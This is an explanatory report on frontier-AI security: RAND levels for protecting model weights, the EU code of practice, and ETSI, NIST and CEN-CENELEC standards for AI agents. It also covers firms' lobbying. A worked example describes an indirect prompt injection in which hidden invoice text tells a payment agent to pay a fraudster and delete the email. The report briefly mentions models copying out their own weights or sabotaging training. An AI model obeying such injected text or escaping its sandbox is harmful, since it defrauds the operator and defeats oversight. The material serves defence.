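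An intruder who gets past all this still has to copy the file out, and a limit on outgoing data makes that slow. A 1-terabyte file, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to send over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 9 days, which gives monitors time to notice the traffic and cut the connection. The slower connection can still carry roughly 200,000 words of text per second, which is ample for a research team.

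A thief can improve on these figures. Storing each number less precisely can shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, which reduces the nine days to a little over two. An intruder who controls several connections can split the file between them. One who takes over the software that enforces the limit can remove the limit, so SL4 requires hardware to enforce it. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both may be right about different systems. A research cluster sends out little data, but a service with hundreds of millions of users sends out so much that a thief could hide a model in the traffic. These limits don't stop distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers.

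Insider-threat programmes deal with people who have legitimate access. Developers check employees' backgrounds, train staff to report suspicious behaviour and watch for unusual use of the weights. At SL4 they also test employees' integrity from time to time. These controls also catch some outsiders, because a hacker using an employee's login shows up in the system as that employee.

### The EU code of practice

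The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns many of these measures into commitments. The AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). By August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to meet the duties that the safety and security chapter covers.

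Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer begins by writing a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. The developer must add any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. It must then adopt measures that meet the goal, and an appendix lists them. They include:

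- a register of every device and location that holds weights
- encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys on a dedicated security chip
- confidential computing, "as appropriate"
- a check at least every six months on which people and programs may reach the weights
- limits on outgoing data, and on the number of people who can bypass the hardened interface
- background checks and integrity tests for staff
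- red teaming, bug bounties and a security team that responds to alerts.

The developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase measures in as its models become more capable. The code's section on insiders also covers the model itself. It lists sandboxes to keep a model from copying its own weights out of the company, and checks of the training data for signs of tampering to reduce the risk that a model sabotages training.

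The final version of the chapter specifies no RAND level and cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that developers can compare their measures with when they report to the AI Office. The third draft, from March 2025, had set SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum. The final version keeps much of that minimum in substance, because it covers criminals and insiders, the attackers SL3 addresses. Some of its listed measures go beyond SL3, since RAND places confidential computing and integrity tests at SL4.

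There is a fair case for leaving the level out, since naming one would have tied a European rule to a list that an American organisation can revise and that its authors did not intend as a standard. But a named level would have given the AI Office an external benchmark. Now the developer decides whether a foreign intelligence service counts as an "expected" attacker, and the AI Office has to dispute that judgement case by case.

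The code is also less strict than RAND about outside reviews. RAND makes external security reviews mandatory from SL2, whereas the code calls for them only where a developer's own expertise is inadequate. Security firms had more success on other points. HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* reports that the company urged the drafters to include red teaming, bug bounties and a process for reporting flaws, and that the final text reflects many of its recommendations.

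### How far developers have got

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, according to two people familiar with security reviews of the companies. The *Financial Times* published their account on 4 December 2026, and *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarised it the next day. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". If these accounts are right, the companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a capable state.

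Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because many SL3 measures, such as the approval rules for copying weights, cannot be seen from outside. Reuters could not confirm the newspaper's report. Yet Anthropic had already come close to the same conclusion in its own risk report of August 2026. Faisal recounts that the company conceded there that its security for models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met the higher bar.

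A developer's admission against its own interest is stronger evidence than an anonymous rating, and here the two largely agree. Other developers disclose less. The International AI Safety Report found that some had committed to protecting their model weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

In September 2026, three people from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they did so within a bug-hunting programme. The episode shows that a small team with a commercial AI model could get through the outer defences of a leading developer. It does not place OpenAI on RAND's scale, because breaking into a company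 falls far short of stealing its model weights.

### Objections to stronger protection

Security at the higher levels is expensive and hinders research. Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow model development, according to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. A researcher who must wait for two approvals and work in a sealed room runs fewer experiments. Hardened interfaces recover some of that lost time, but RAND accepts that SL4 reduces productivity considerably more than the levels below it.

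A company that accepts these costs alone may fall behind rivals that do not, which is the main argument for common requirements. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND consulted for its 2024 report, said that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways to bring this about:

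- binding government standards
- security conditions for selling to the federal government
- certification run by the industry
- voluntary cooperation with government.

Mitch and colleagues expected binding standards to protect models best, including against states, but also to burden companies the most. Voluntary cooperation would burden companies the least but protect only some areas. They did not recommend one approach over the others, because the choice depends on how dangerous one expects the models to become.

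Another objection is that anyone can already download the weights of some models. Guarding a copy of such a model is pointless, and a closed model that is barely better than a free one is hardly worth stealing. China's developers have embraced open-weight models and are narrowing the gap with American ones, according to researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). The EU code therefore exempts any model that is less capable than at least one downloadable model. This keeps the duty to protect weights on the models whose theft would matter most, but the exemption is loosely worded. The code does not explain how to compare two models when one is worse at most tasks but better at breaking into computers.

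The most serious doubt is whether any company can stop a determined state. Intruders have breached American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could then protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers. Even SL5 requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those attackers' top-priority operations.

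However, a leading state can run only a handful of these highest-priority operations a year, compared with more than a hundred standard ones, so stealing a model from a developer at SL4 would use up one of that handful. Delaying a theft also helps, because a model stolen a year late may no longer be among the best. Nevo goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and calls for a national programme to reach the top level.

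Nevo also warns that AI will increasingly help attackers with few resources. This could make RAND's published lists of security measures, which date from 2024, outdated. RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop, so the measures for that level have to grow as the attacker improves. A developer that completed every SL3 measure on those lists in 2026 might still be vulnerable to criminals who could use a good AI model to do what only states could do before.

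## What do government standards ask of companies that run AI agents?

Any company can run an AI agent, not only the few that own a frontier model worth stealing. Government-backed standards ask companies that run agents to give them few permissions, record what they do and keep a person able to step in. Most of these standards are voluntary, and few are finished. By December 2026, Britain's code of practice and a European standard built on it were final, but neither contains rules written for agents. American agencies had also finished guidance on incidents involving agents, but it mainly covers agents in training and testing, and NIST was still drafting most of its other advice on agents. Another European standard, meant to support Article 15 of the AI Act, had reached a public draft.

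### Why agents strain ordinary security

Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data. When a customer types "delete all orders" into a web form, the program can send those words to the database marked as data, and the database stores them without acting on them. No equivalent marking guarantees that a language model will treat text only as data. The model receives instructions and data together and infers from wording and position which parts to follow. Training gives models a strong tendency to favour the owner's instructions but doesn't guarantee that they will.

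Prompt injection exploits this weakness. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from two European standards bodies, distinguishes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the AI system instructions as input, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts them in a document, web page or other data that the system processes later. The indirect form is the bigger problem for agents, because the attacker needs no account on the system and may only have to send an email.

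The agent's permissions determine how much damage follows. Access controls check whether an account may make a payment, so an agent whose account has that permission can make the payment even when a stranger's email prompted it. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adds that an agent may have access to data and tools that its user normally doesn't. In that case even an honest employee could obtain confidential files by asking the agent for them.

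### Why a good refusal rate is not enough

Suppose a model ignores hidden instructions 99 times out of 100. If an attacker sends 100 messages and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the model ignores 99.9% of attacks, the attacker needs about 1,000 messages to reach the same odds, and email costs almost nothing to send.

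Real attempts are not independent. If a message fails against a model once, an identical copy will probably fail too, which helps the defender. But an attacker who can see which attempts fail can reword the next one, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such rewording on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks got through. Designers typically test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr's team instead adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

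These attackers had more time, computing power and knowledge of the defences than an ordinary fraudster would, so a company should not expect 90% of the attacks in its daily mail to succeed. The study shows that a defence's success against old attacks is poor evidence that it will stop new ones. Two American think tanks cited similar figures in their comments to NIST, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary of the comments the agency received. A company therefore has to assume that its agent will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and limit the damage the agent can do when that happens.

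### The British code and the ETSI standard

Britain's government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification that April. The specification had 13 principles, divided into 72 items that a company could track, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported. ETSI adopted it as a full European standard on 8 December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the standard also builds on earlier guidelines by the British and American cybersecurity agencies. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

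ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025) covers a system's whole life, from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company that claims to follow the standard has to meet the requirements, but the standard itself obliges nobody to make that claim. Three of its provisions matter most for agents:

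- Developers and operators shall grant an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and shall assess the risks of those permissions.
- Operators shall log what the system and its users do.
- Developers and operators should make human oversight possible. If they rely on it to control a risk, they shall build technical measures that support it.

Another provision covers weaknesses that developers cannot fix, which currently include prompt injection. It requires developers to tell the companies that operate their systems about these weaknesses, and requires those companies to tell users. Otherwise, a business that buys an agent might assume that its supplier had solved the problem. ETSI also acknowledges that some added risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies.

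The standard names indirect prompt injection as a risk in its introduction but has no separate provisions for agents. A company that decided its agent needed the power to pay anyone could grant that power and still meet the requirement on permissions. The standard recommends independent security testers but does not require them.

### NIST's drafts

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used voluntary list of security outcomes, to AI. For each outcome, such as "Log records are generated", the draft gives advice and proposes a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. The part on protecting AI systems gives priority 1 to identities, permissions and logs, priority 2 to limits on running code and reaching networks, and priority 3 to incident response plans. Many entries say only that standard cybersecurity practices apply, which supports the view that securing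 AI is still mostly ordinary security work.

NIST published this preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. It held three working sessions on the text that spring. The project has since been renamed, and its page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in November. The Cybersecurity Coalition told NIST that the draft did not address the demands AI agents place on identity management, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which runs the coalition.

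NIST's own control overlays for AI should eventually be more specific. They adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies must use and many companies use by choice. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can also fill in values the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue lets organisations choose how often to review their accounts, and an overlay could set a monthly review for agents.

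NIST plans one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents that work together, both proposed in August 2025. Groups need separate treatment because an agent misled by an instruction in an email can pass it to a second agent, which never saw the email and has no basis for rejecting the instruction. In January 2026, NIST released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications, and asked for comments on its structure and level of detail (NIST, 2026). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026, lists no finished overlay and no draft for agents.

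In January 2026, NIST also asked the public how to secure agents. The answers were meant to inform "technical guidelines and best practices", CIO Dive reported. More than 80 substantive comments arrived in March. The agency has since published material on parts of the problem, but no general guide:

- NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from February, consists largely of questions, such as how a company might identify its agents and which existing standards need changing.
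- Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, began a series of posts on agent identity on the agency's blog.
- A draft catalogue of attacks on AI, which NIST released on 9 November, covers attacks on agents and ways to reduce the harm. Comments close on 18 December.
- NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is finished, but mainly concerns agents in training and testing.

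NIST also plans to demonstrate how existing identity technology could work for agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the demonstration will focus on agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. That is a sensible place to start, but many of the hard cases involve emails, websites and banks that the company doesn't control.

### The European draft for the AI Act

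CEN and CENELEC are writing the harmonised standard for the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. They circulated a draft in May 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that Germany's standards body took comments on it until 15 July. They have shortened their usual procedure because the Act's standards are late. If the response to a draft is positive, they can skip the final vote, and CEN and CENELEC (2025) explained that any comments will then wait for the next version. Companies get a standard sooner this way, but it may be published with known faults.

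Under the draft, a provider identifies the system's circumstances, weaknesses, threats and risks, then selects measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and limit attacks. The draft separately covers each attack that Article 15 lists, such as data poisoning. It also defines both forms of prompt injection, which the article does not name, and includes a clause on threats to generative models. That clause is about a page long, compared with more than two pages on data poisoning.

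The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. This avoids duplication, but many of the controls that limit the damage from a successful prompt injection, such as narrow permissions, are conventional, so a company that read only this standard could miss them. The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another if it justifies the change in its technical documentation.

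The standard is written for high-risk systems, so many business agents will fall outside it. Software that reads invoices and pays suppliers, for example, is unlikely to count as high-risk. CEN and CENELEC allow providers of other systems to use the standard voluntarily.

### One agent and one fraudulent invoice

An imaginary wholesaler uses an agent to read its accounts mailbox, match invoices to orders and pay suppliers. An employee must approve any payment above €5,000. A fraudster sends an invoice for €4,800 in the name of a real supplier. In hidden text in the message, the fraudster tells the agent that the supplier has a new bank account and instructs it to pay at once and then delete the message. The model follows the instructions.

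The wholesaler's first control is to give the agent its own identity. If the agent logged in as Maria, the bookkeeper, the bank's records would show only that Maria had paid. NIST's draft profile recommends unique, traceable credentials for AI systems. NIST also says that an agent's credentials and rights should be tied to the person or system operating it, which matters especially in finance, where a company may have to prove who authorised a transaction. A digital token can make this link by showing that the agent acts for Maria and may do only certain things. The wholesaler can then trace the agent's actions and cut off its access without locking Maria out. But a separate identity does not stop this fraud, because the hijacked agent still has valid credentials.

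Both the ETSI standard and NIST's draft call for least privilege, which means giving an account only the permissions its job requires. The wholesaler lets the agent read one mailbox but not delete or forward messages, and pay from one account that holds a limited balance. The agent therefore cannot delete the fraudster's email or send out the payroll. But its job still requires it to read strangers' invoices and pay money, and those permissions are enough for the fraud to work.

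Read permissions are also harder to limit than they look. Megas and colleagues compare an ordinary database query, which returns exactly the records it specifies, with an AI search, which retrieves whatever seems related in meaning. The AI search is more convenient but gives the company less control over what comes back. If the agent can search the whole finance folder, an attacker may be able to extract a confidential contract by putting a well-chosen question in an invoice that the agent reads.

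Isolation limits the computers and networks an agent can reach. The wholesaler runs its agent on a separate virtual machine that can connect only to the mail server and the payment service. For agents that can run code, the NIST draft advises that this ability be "curtailed, sandboxed, subject to approval and monitoring, or completely disallowed" in most applications. If the fraudster had attached a malicious program, isolation would probably have kept it from spreading to the warehouse computers. Isolation would not stop the agent from paying the false invoice, because the agent is allowed to reach the payment service. Isolation can also fail, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed.

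An enforcement layer outside the model would stop the payment. This layer is ordinary software that permits or blocks an agent's actions by fixed rules, regardless of the model's output. The wholesaler's rules allow payments only to bank accounts in a supplier register that the agent cannot edit, only for amounts that match an order, and only up to €20,000 a day. The software blocks the payment because the new account is not in the register, and rewording the email would not help the fraudster because the software does not read it.

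The rules work only if the records they rely on are correct. If the fraudster phones an employee and persuades them to change the supplier's account in the register, the software will approve the payment. Rules are also much easier to write for payments, where software can compare two account numbers, than for open-ended work. Software cannot easily tell, for example, whether a reply to a customer reveals too much.

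*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this approach by presenting a strict version called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against security policies before performing it. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%. The guarantee does not cover every harm, since a false figure in an invoice can still lead to a wrong answer. Someone also has to write the policies. Much of the team worked at Google, which sells AI agents. Still, the result suggests that an agent can have strong protection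 and remain useful.

None of the standards clearly requires a layer of fixed rules outside the model for an agent that makes payments. The ETSI standard requires systems to withstand attacks but leaves the means to the company. NIST's draft recommends "human approval or policy-based checks", but only in advice about AI tools that change a company's network. Security and AI companies asked NIST for a layer of fixed rules. Some of them sell such products, but the CaMeL results support the request, as does the fact that an attack with a small chance of success will probably work if it is repeated often enough.

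Logs let the wholesaler find out afterwards what happened, though they don't stop a payment by themselves. The ETSI standard requires operators to keep logs and recommends analysing them for unusual behaviour. In Europe, logging also has its own draft standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Logs must also record the right things. If a log includes the blocked transfer but not the email that the agent had just read, the wholesaler will know what the agent tried to do but not why. Recording everything creates a different risk, because logs can contain passwords. In the Fireworks AI breach, credentials left in Cursor's records of agent activity helped the attacker get further.

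Human approval protects against large mistakes. Docusign, which sells contract-management software, gave NIST the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint. The wholesaler's €5,000 limit would stop that renewal for approval, but not the fraudster's €4,800 payment. Without a daily cap, 20 such payments would cost €96,000, and nobody would have to approve them. Attackers can often guess a limit, so a company needs to cap the total as well as each payment.

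Lowering the limit to zero would not solve the problem. If the agent makes 200 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes, an employee would spend almost seven hours a day on approvals and would soon start clicking "yes" without looking. *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a blog post on NIST's advice by the company Captain Compliance, recommends reserving human approval for rare steps with a large impact. The approver should also see the account number from the payment system, because a summary written by the agent may repeat the fraudster's story.

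The last control is revocation, which means withdrawing the agent's access after something goes wrong. The NIST draft recommends that response plans for AI incidents include reducing a model's access to data, tools or networks, finding the cause in the logs, and restoring a stable version. The ETSI standard requires a tested incident plan. Revocation prevents further payments but does not recover money already sent. It may also take effect late, because some access tokens keep working until they expire.

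An agent can act much faster than a person can notice. If the wholesaler had no enforcement layer, an agent making one €4,800 payment every ten seconds would send out €432,000 in the 15 minutes an employee might take to react. The daily cap would limit the loss to €20,000. A company that cannot be sure of reacting quickly should set low caps in advance.

### How far companies have adopted the controls

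Evidence on adoption is thin, and much of it comes from vendors. NIST writes that businesses and identity companies agree that agents need their own identities, and that many vendors are building products to manage those identities. Such products are therefore on the way, but this does not show that customers use them well. In the comments that Wallsten and Oh Lam summarise, the companies recommending least privilege and isolation included Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat and Splunk, which all sell business software. Their advice agrees with long experience in ordinary computer security, but it does not show how much these controls reduce attacks on agents.

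The evidence that logging is immature is somewhat better because it does not come only from vendors. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, told NIST that standards for logging and observing agents were underdeveloped. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit, told NIST the same.

The misuse of keys that customers had given to Fireworks also suggests that some companies have not yet applied older advice to their AI suppliers. Captain Compliance reports that NIST's staff advised companies to compare their identity systems with current standards before adding more agents. Shared passwords and overly broad permissions were already a risk when only people used them, and an agent can misuse them faster. Such advice is still voluntary, but companies may find it hard to ignore if, as Wallsten and Oh Lam expect,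 courts, insurers and government buyers treat a published NIST standard as the benchmark.

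## What do security firms ask for when governments consult them?

Security firms mostly ask for voluntary guidance that builds on existing standards and recommends the kinds of control they sell. Much of this advice is sound, and people with nothing to sell often give it too. The firms usually make their requests in writing when an agency consults the public. NIST publishes the comments it receives on AI agents, so anyone can compare a firm's requests with its products and with what NIST later writes.

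### From question to final text

In a consultation, an agency usually publishes a question or an early proposal for companies, researchers and the public to comment on. The agency then writes a draft, takes comments on that, and publishes a final text. An American agency that makes a binding regulation generally has to answer the significant comments. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so NIST can adopt a suggestion without crediting anyone or ignore it without explaining why.

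NIST took the first step on AI agents on 8 January 2026, when it issued its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Its AI centre, then called CAISI, asked about threats to agents, ways to protect them, ways to assess their security, limits on where they operate, and what the government should do. Commenters had two months, and NIST told those with little time which nine questions to answer first. It excluded ordinary chatbots and attacks that people carry out with agents. It said only that responses "may inform" its work, and it warned that it would post every comment unredacted.

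NIST's Cyber AI Profile is further along. The agency published a concept paper and heard from companies in early 2025, then released a draft in December. The draft received more than 1,400 comments, though a single letter can contain a dozen comments. Before two working sessions in the spring of 2026, NIST published essays that listed options for revising the draft and marked the option it preferred. It was still reviewing comments in November, so these essays are the best available evidence of how it used the advice.

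### What commenters wanted for AI agents

NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on agents by the March deadline. Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Tech Policy Institute, an American think tank, found that the most common request was to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations wanted NIST to add material on agents to its current publications rather than write separate rules. A company that already follows the Cybersecurity Framework would then have to learn only the additions. This suits companies that have already paid to comply with the existing documents, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a university research centre with no AI products to sell, wanted the same thing.

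Many commenters also wanted controls outside the model. Wallsten and Oh Lam name Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, as supporters of at least one layer of fixed rules. The Forum's support is the most telling, because its members would be admitting that their own models' defences are not enough. Such a layer could also suit these developers, because it puts more of the work on the companies that use the models.

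CrowdStrike's position is less clear. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (9 March 2026), the company recommended "guardrails" on agents' actions but did not say that these must be fixed rules outside the model. Wallsten and Oh Lam list two CrowdStrike filings, so the request for fixed rules may come from the other.

A third group of commenters focused on identity. Okta wanted companies to treat agents as "first-class digital identities", with their own credentials and permissions. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry association, explained why agent identity matters outside a company's own network. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, the coalition pointed out that websites' bot detectors are built mainly to block automated visitors. A shop that wants to sell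 to a customer's agent has to tell that agent apart from a malicious bot and needs proof that the customer authorised the purchase. The coalition asked for a standard way to link an agent cryptographically to the person it acts for, without giving the agent that person's password.

Some of the most useful comments pointed out gaps in existing rules. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Those definitions were written with intruders in mind, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier may have had permission for every action it took. Researchers at Princeton argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would average one failure a day at the lower figure and one every 100 days at the higher.

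NIST staff reached a similar overall view of the comments. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats, that security worries are holding back their adoption, and that ordinary security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters also wanted the government to explain how to put its advice into practice. Cybersecurity Dive reported that trade groups asked for reference implementations, working examples that other companies can copy. These would probably help small companies most, since they cannot afford to design their own.

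### What the firms asked for, and what they sell

CrowdStrike's requests closely match the products it sells. In March 2026 it recommended four kinds of product to NIST by their trade names, all of which it sells. Endpoint detection and response monitors laptops and servers, and identity threat detection and response monitors logins. A "Next-Gen SIEM" collects security records from the whole company in one place. The newest, AI detection and response (AIDR), finds the AI systems employees use, monitors what agents do and blocks some of their actions.

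CrowdStrike had been more specific in January, when its comment on the draft Cyber AI Profile (2026) urged NIST to give top priority to seven of the draft's security outcomes, including threat hunting, network monitoring and identity management. The company also wanted NIST to recommend an approach "like AIDR" throughout. It asked NIST to tell organisations to work on the draft's three areas (Secure, Thwart and Defend) at once. There is a security argument for this, since an unprotected AI-based defence is itself a weak point. But NIST would also be advising a company that only wanted to protect its chatbot to adopt AI-based defence, which CrowdStrike sells.

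HackerOne's requests follow the same pattern. Its *RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2024) asked NIST to write a technical guide to AI testing, based partly on HackerOne's own playbook. The playbook favours tests lasting 15 to 60 days and a mix of fixed fees for taking part and rewards for results. HackerOne's *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (NISTIR 8596)* (2026) asked NIST to name bug bounties in that profile. Its *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), addressed to the White House science office, mainly asked for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith.

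SentinelOne asked NIST in 2024 to define terms such as "incident" the same way in its AI and cybersecurity frameworks. It also wanted separate versions for different industries, starting with the 16 sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Palo Alto Networks recommended that companies give AI agents few permissions, isolate them and control them while they run. Two weeks after comments closed, SiliconANGLE's *The agentic era* (2026) covered the launch of Prisma AIRS 3.0, Palo Alto Networks' new product for securing AI agents.

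| Firm or association | Main requests | What it or its members sell |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Higher priority for monitoring, identity and threat hunting; AIDR recommended throughout; no fixed technical requirements | Software that monitors computers, logins and AI systems; threat hunting; AI agents for security teams |
| HackerOne | Bug bounties named in guidance; a guide to AI testing; legal protection for researchers | Bug bounties, programmes for reporting flaws, AI red teaming |
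| Palo Alto Networks | Few permissions, isolation, and control of agents while they run | A security platform, including Prisma AIRS for AI agents |
| SentinelOne | The same terms across frameworks; versions for each industry; voluntary guidance | A security platform, including the AI assistant Purple AI |
| Okta | An identity for each agent; human approval for important actions | Software that manages logins and permissions |
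| Cybersecurity Coalition | Guidance that builds on existing standards; more on governance, agents and identity | Security and other technology products |
| Hacking Policy Council | A clear line between security flaws and problems such as bias; red teaming; bug bounties | Testing, among other services |

The table shows a close match, but not whether firms recommend measures because they believe in them or because they sell them. A firm that believes monitoring is the best defence will both sell it and recommend it. Requests that bring a firm little or no business are therefore more informative.

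In 2024, HackerOne warned NIST not to let red teaming replace other safeguards, such as a process for fixing known flaws. It also asked NIST to cover testing by a company's own staff, which competes with HackerOne's service. SentinelOne, which sells a unified platform, warned that companies could become too dependent on one AI supplier to leave it. The Cybersecurity Coalition told NIST that "black box" models should not be acceptable where agents make important decisions affecting the physical world. That could create work for some of its own members, which also sell AI products.

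Other requests are harder to classify. CrowdStrike advised NIST against widely recommending AI "SBOMs" (lists of an AI system's components) until a government agency had developed them further. This caution is reasonable because the method is immature, but waiting could also spare CrowdStrike the work of producing such lists for its own products.

CrowdStrike opposes fixed requirements, even though a law that required monitoring software would create customers for it. But the company would also have to comply with such rules itself, and fixed lists tend to leave out new kinds of product. If NIST had written such a list in 2024, it would have left out AIDR.

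### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In early 2024 CrowdStrike wrote about AI as a tool for defenders and attackers and did not discuss attacks on AI systems. In *NIST’s Assignments Under Sections 4.1, 4.5 and 11 of the Executive Order* (2024), the company promoted Charlotte, its assistant for security analysts, and recommended that agencies use generative AI trained on sound data, "like Charlotte". It also thought AI was not making already sophisticated attackers more dangerous. By 2026 it was describing models, training data and agents as valuable assets that need protection, and it had a product category for this. SentinelOne looked further ahead in 2024, when it told NIST that companies would need controls on agents that could rent computers, make payments or impersonate people.

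HackerOne moved away from the subject of bias. In 2024 it asked NIST to promote "bias bounties", which reward people for finding unfair results, and described one it had run for Twitter in 2021. In its standard description of itself at the time, it said that it helped reduce "biases and undesirable outputs" and that demand for "secure and ethical AI" was growing. In January 2026 the same passage mentioned only undesirable outputs and "secure AI". This is partly because NIST had asked a narrower question, since the Cyber AI Profile covers only cybersecurity. The administration had also changed, and a company that wants influence has reason to use terms that the current one likes.

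CrowdStrike also adjusted to the change of government. In 2024 it welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI. Its *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sent to the White House science office that October, praised President Trump's "Removing Barriers" order, which had set a different course. But the company's main advice hardly changed. Under both presidents, it asked the government to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

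### Did the advice reach the text?

HackerOne asked NIST in March 2025 to include bug bounties in its Cyber AI Profile. When the draft appeared in December, HackerOne noted that it included red teaming and ways for outsiders to report flaws, but not bug bounties. The company asked again in January 2026 and named the part of the profile where they would fit. The Hacking Policy Council also supported bug bounties, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law.

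The EU's code of practice lists bug bounties, but here too, nobody can show that HackerOne's advice was the reason. Bug bounties and red teaming were common in the industry before HackerOne wrote to either body, so the drafters could have included them anyway.

Commenters found the draft's three priority ranks unclear, and NIST said in its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the April session that it would prefer to drop them. It reasoned that hospitals, shops and power companies have different priorities, that the ranks would soon go out of date, and that they could conflict with those in NIST's other profiles. If NIST drops the ranks, it cannot grant CrowdStrike's request to give seven outcomes higher priority. CrowdStrike's argument against fixed requirements is similar to NIST's point that ranks would soon go out of date.

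The firms had more success with their advice on agents. CrowdStrike and the Cybersecurity Coalition had both asked NIST to cover agents' identities, and CrowdStrike had suggested doing so in the entry on managing identities and credentials. In a second *Discussion Essay* (2026), for its May session, NIST agreed that the profile needed more on agents. It rejected a separate chapter, which organisations might find hard to combine with the rest, and preferred to add advice wherever agents make a real difference. It used the entry CrowdStrike had suggested as its example, and listed possible additions including a unique identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and a way to disable an agent quickly.

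NIST's list also includes limits on transactions and strict checks before an agent uses a tool. These resemble the controls outside the model that commenters on agents had requested in March. If they remain in the final profile, they will fill part of a gap in the December 2025 draft.

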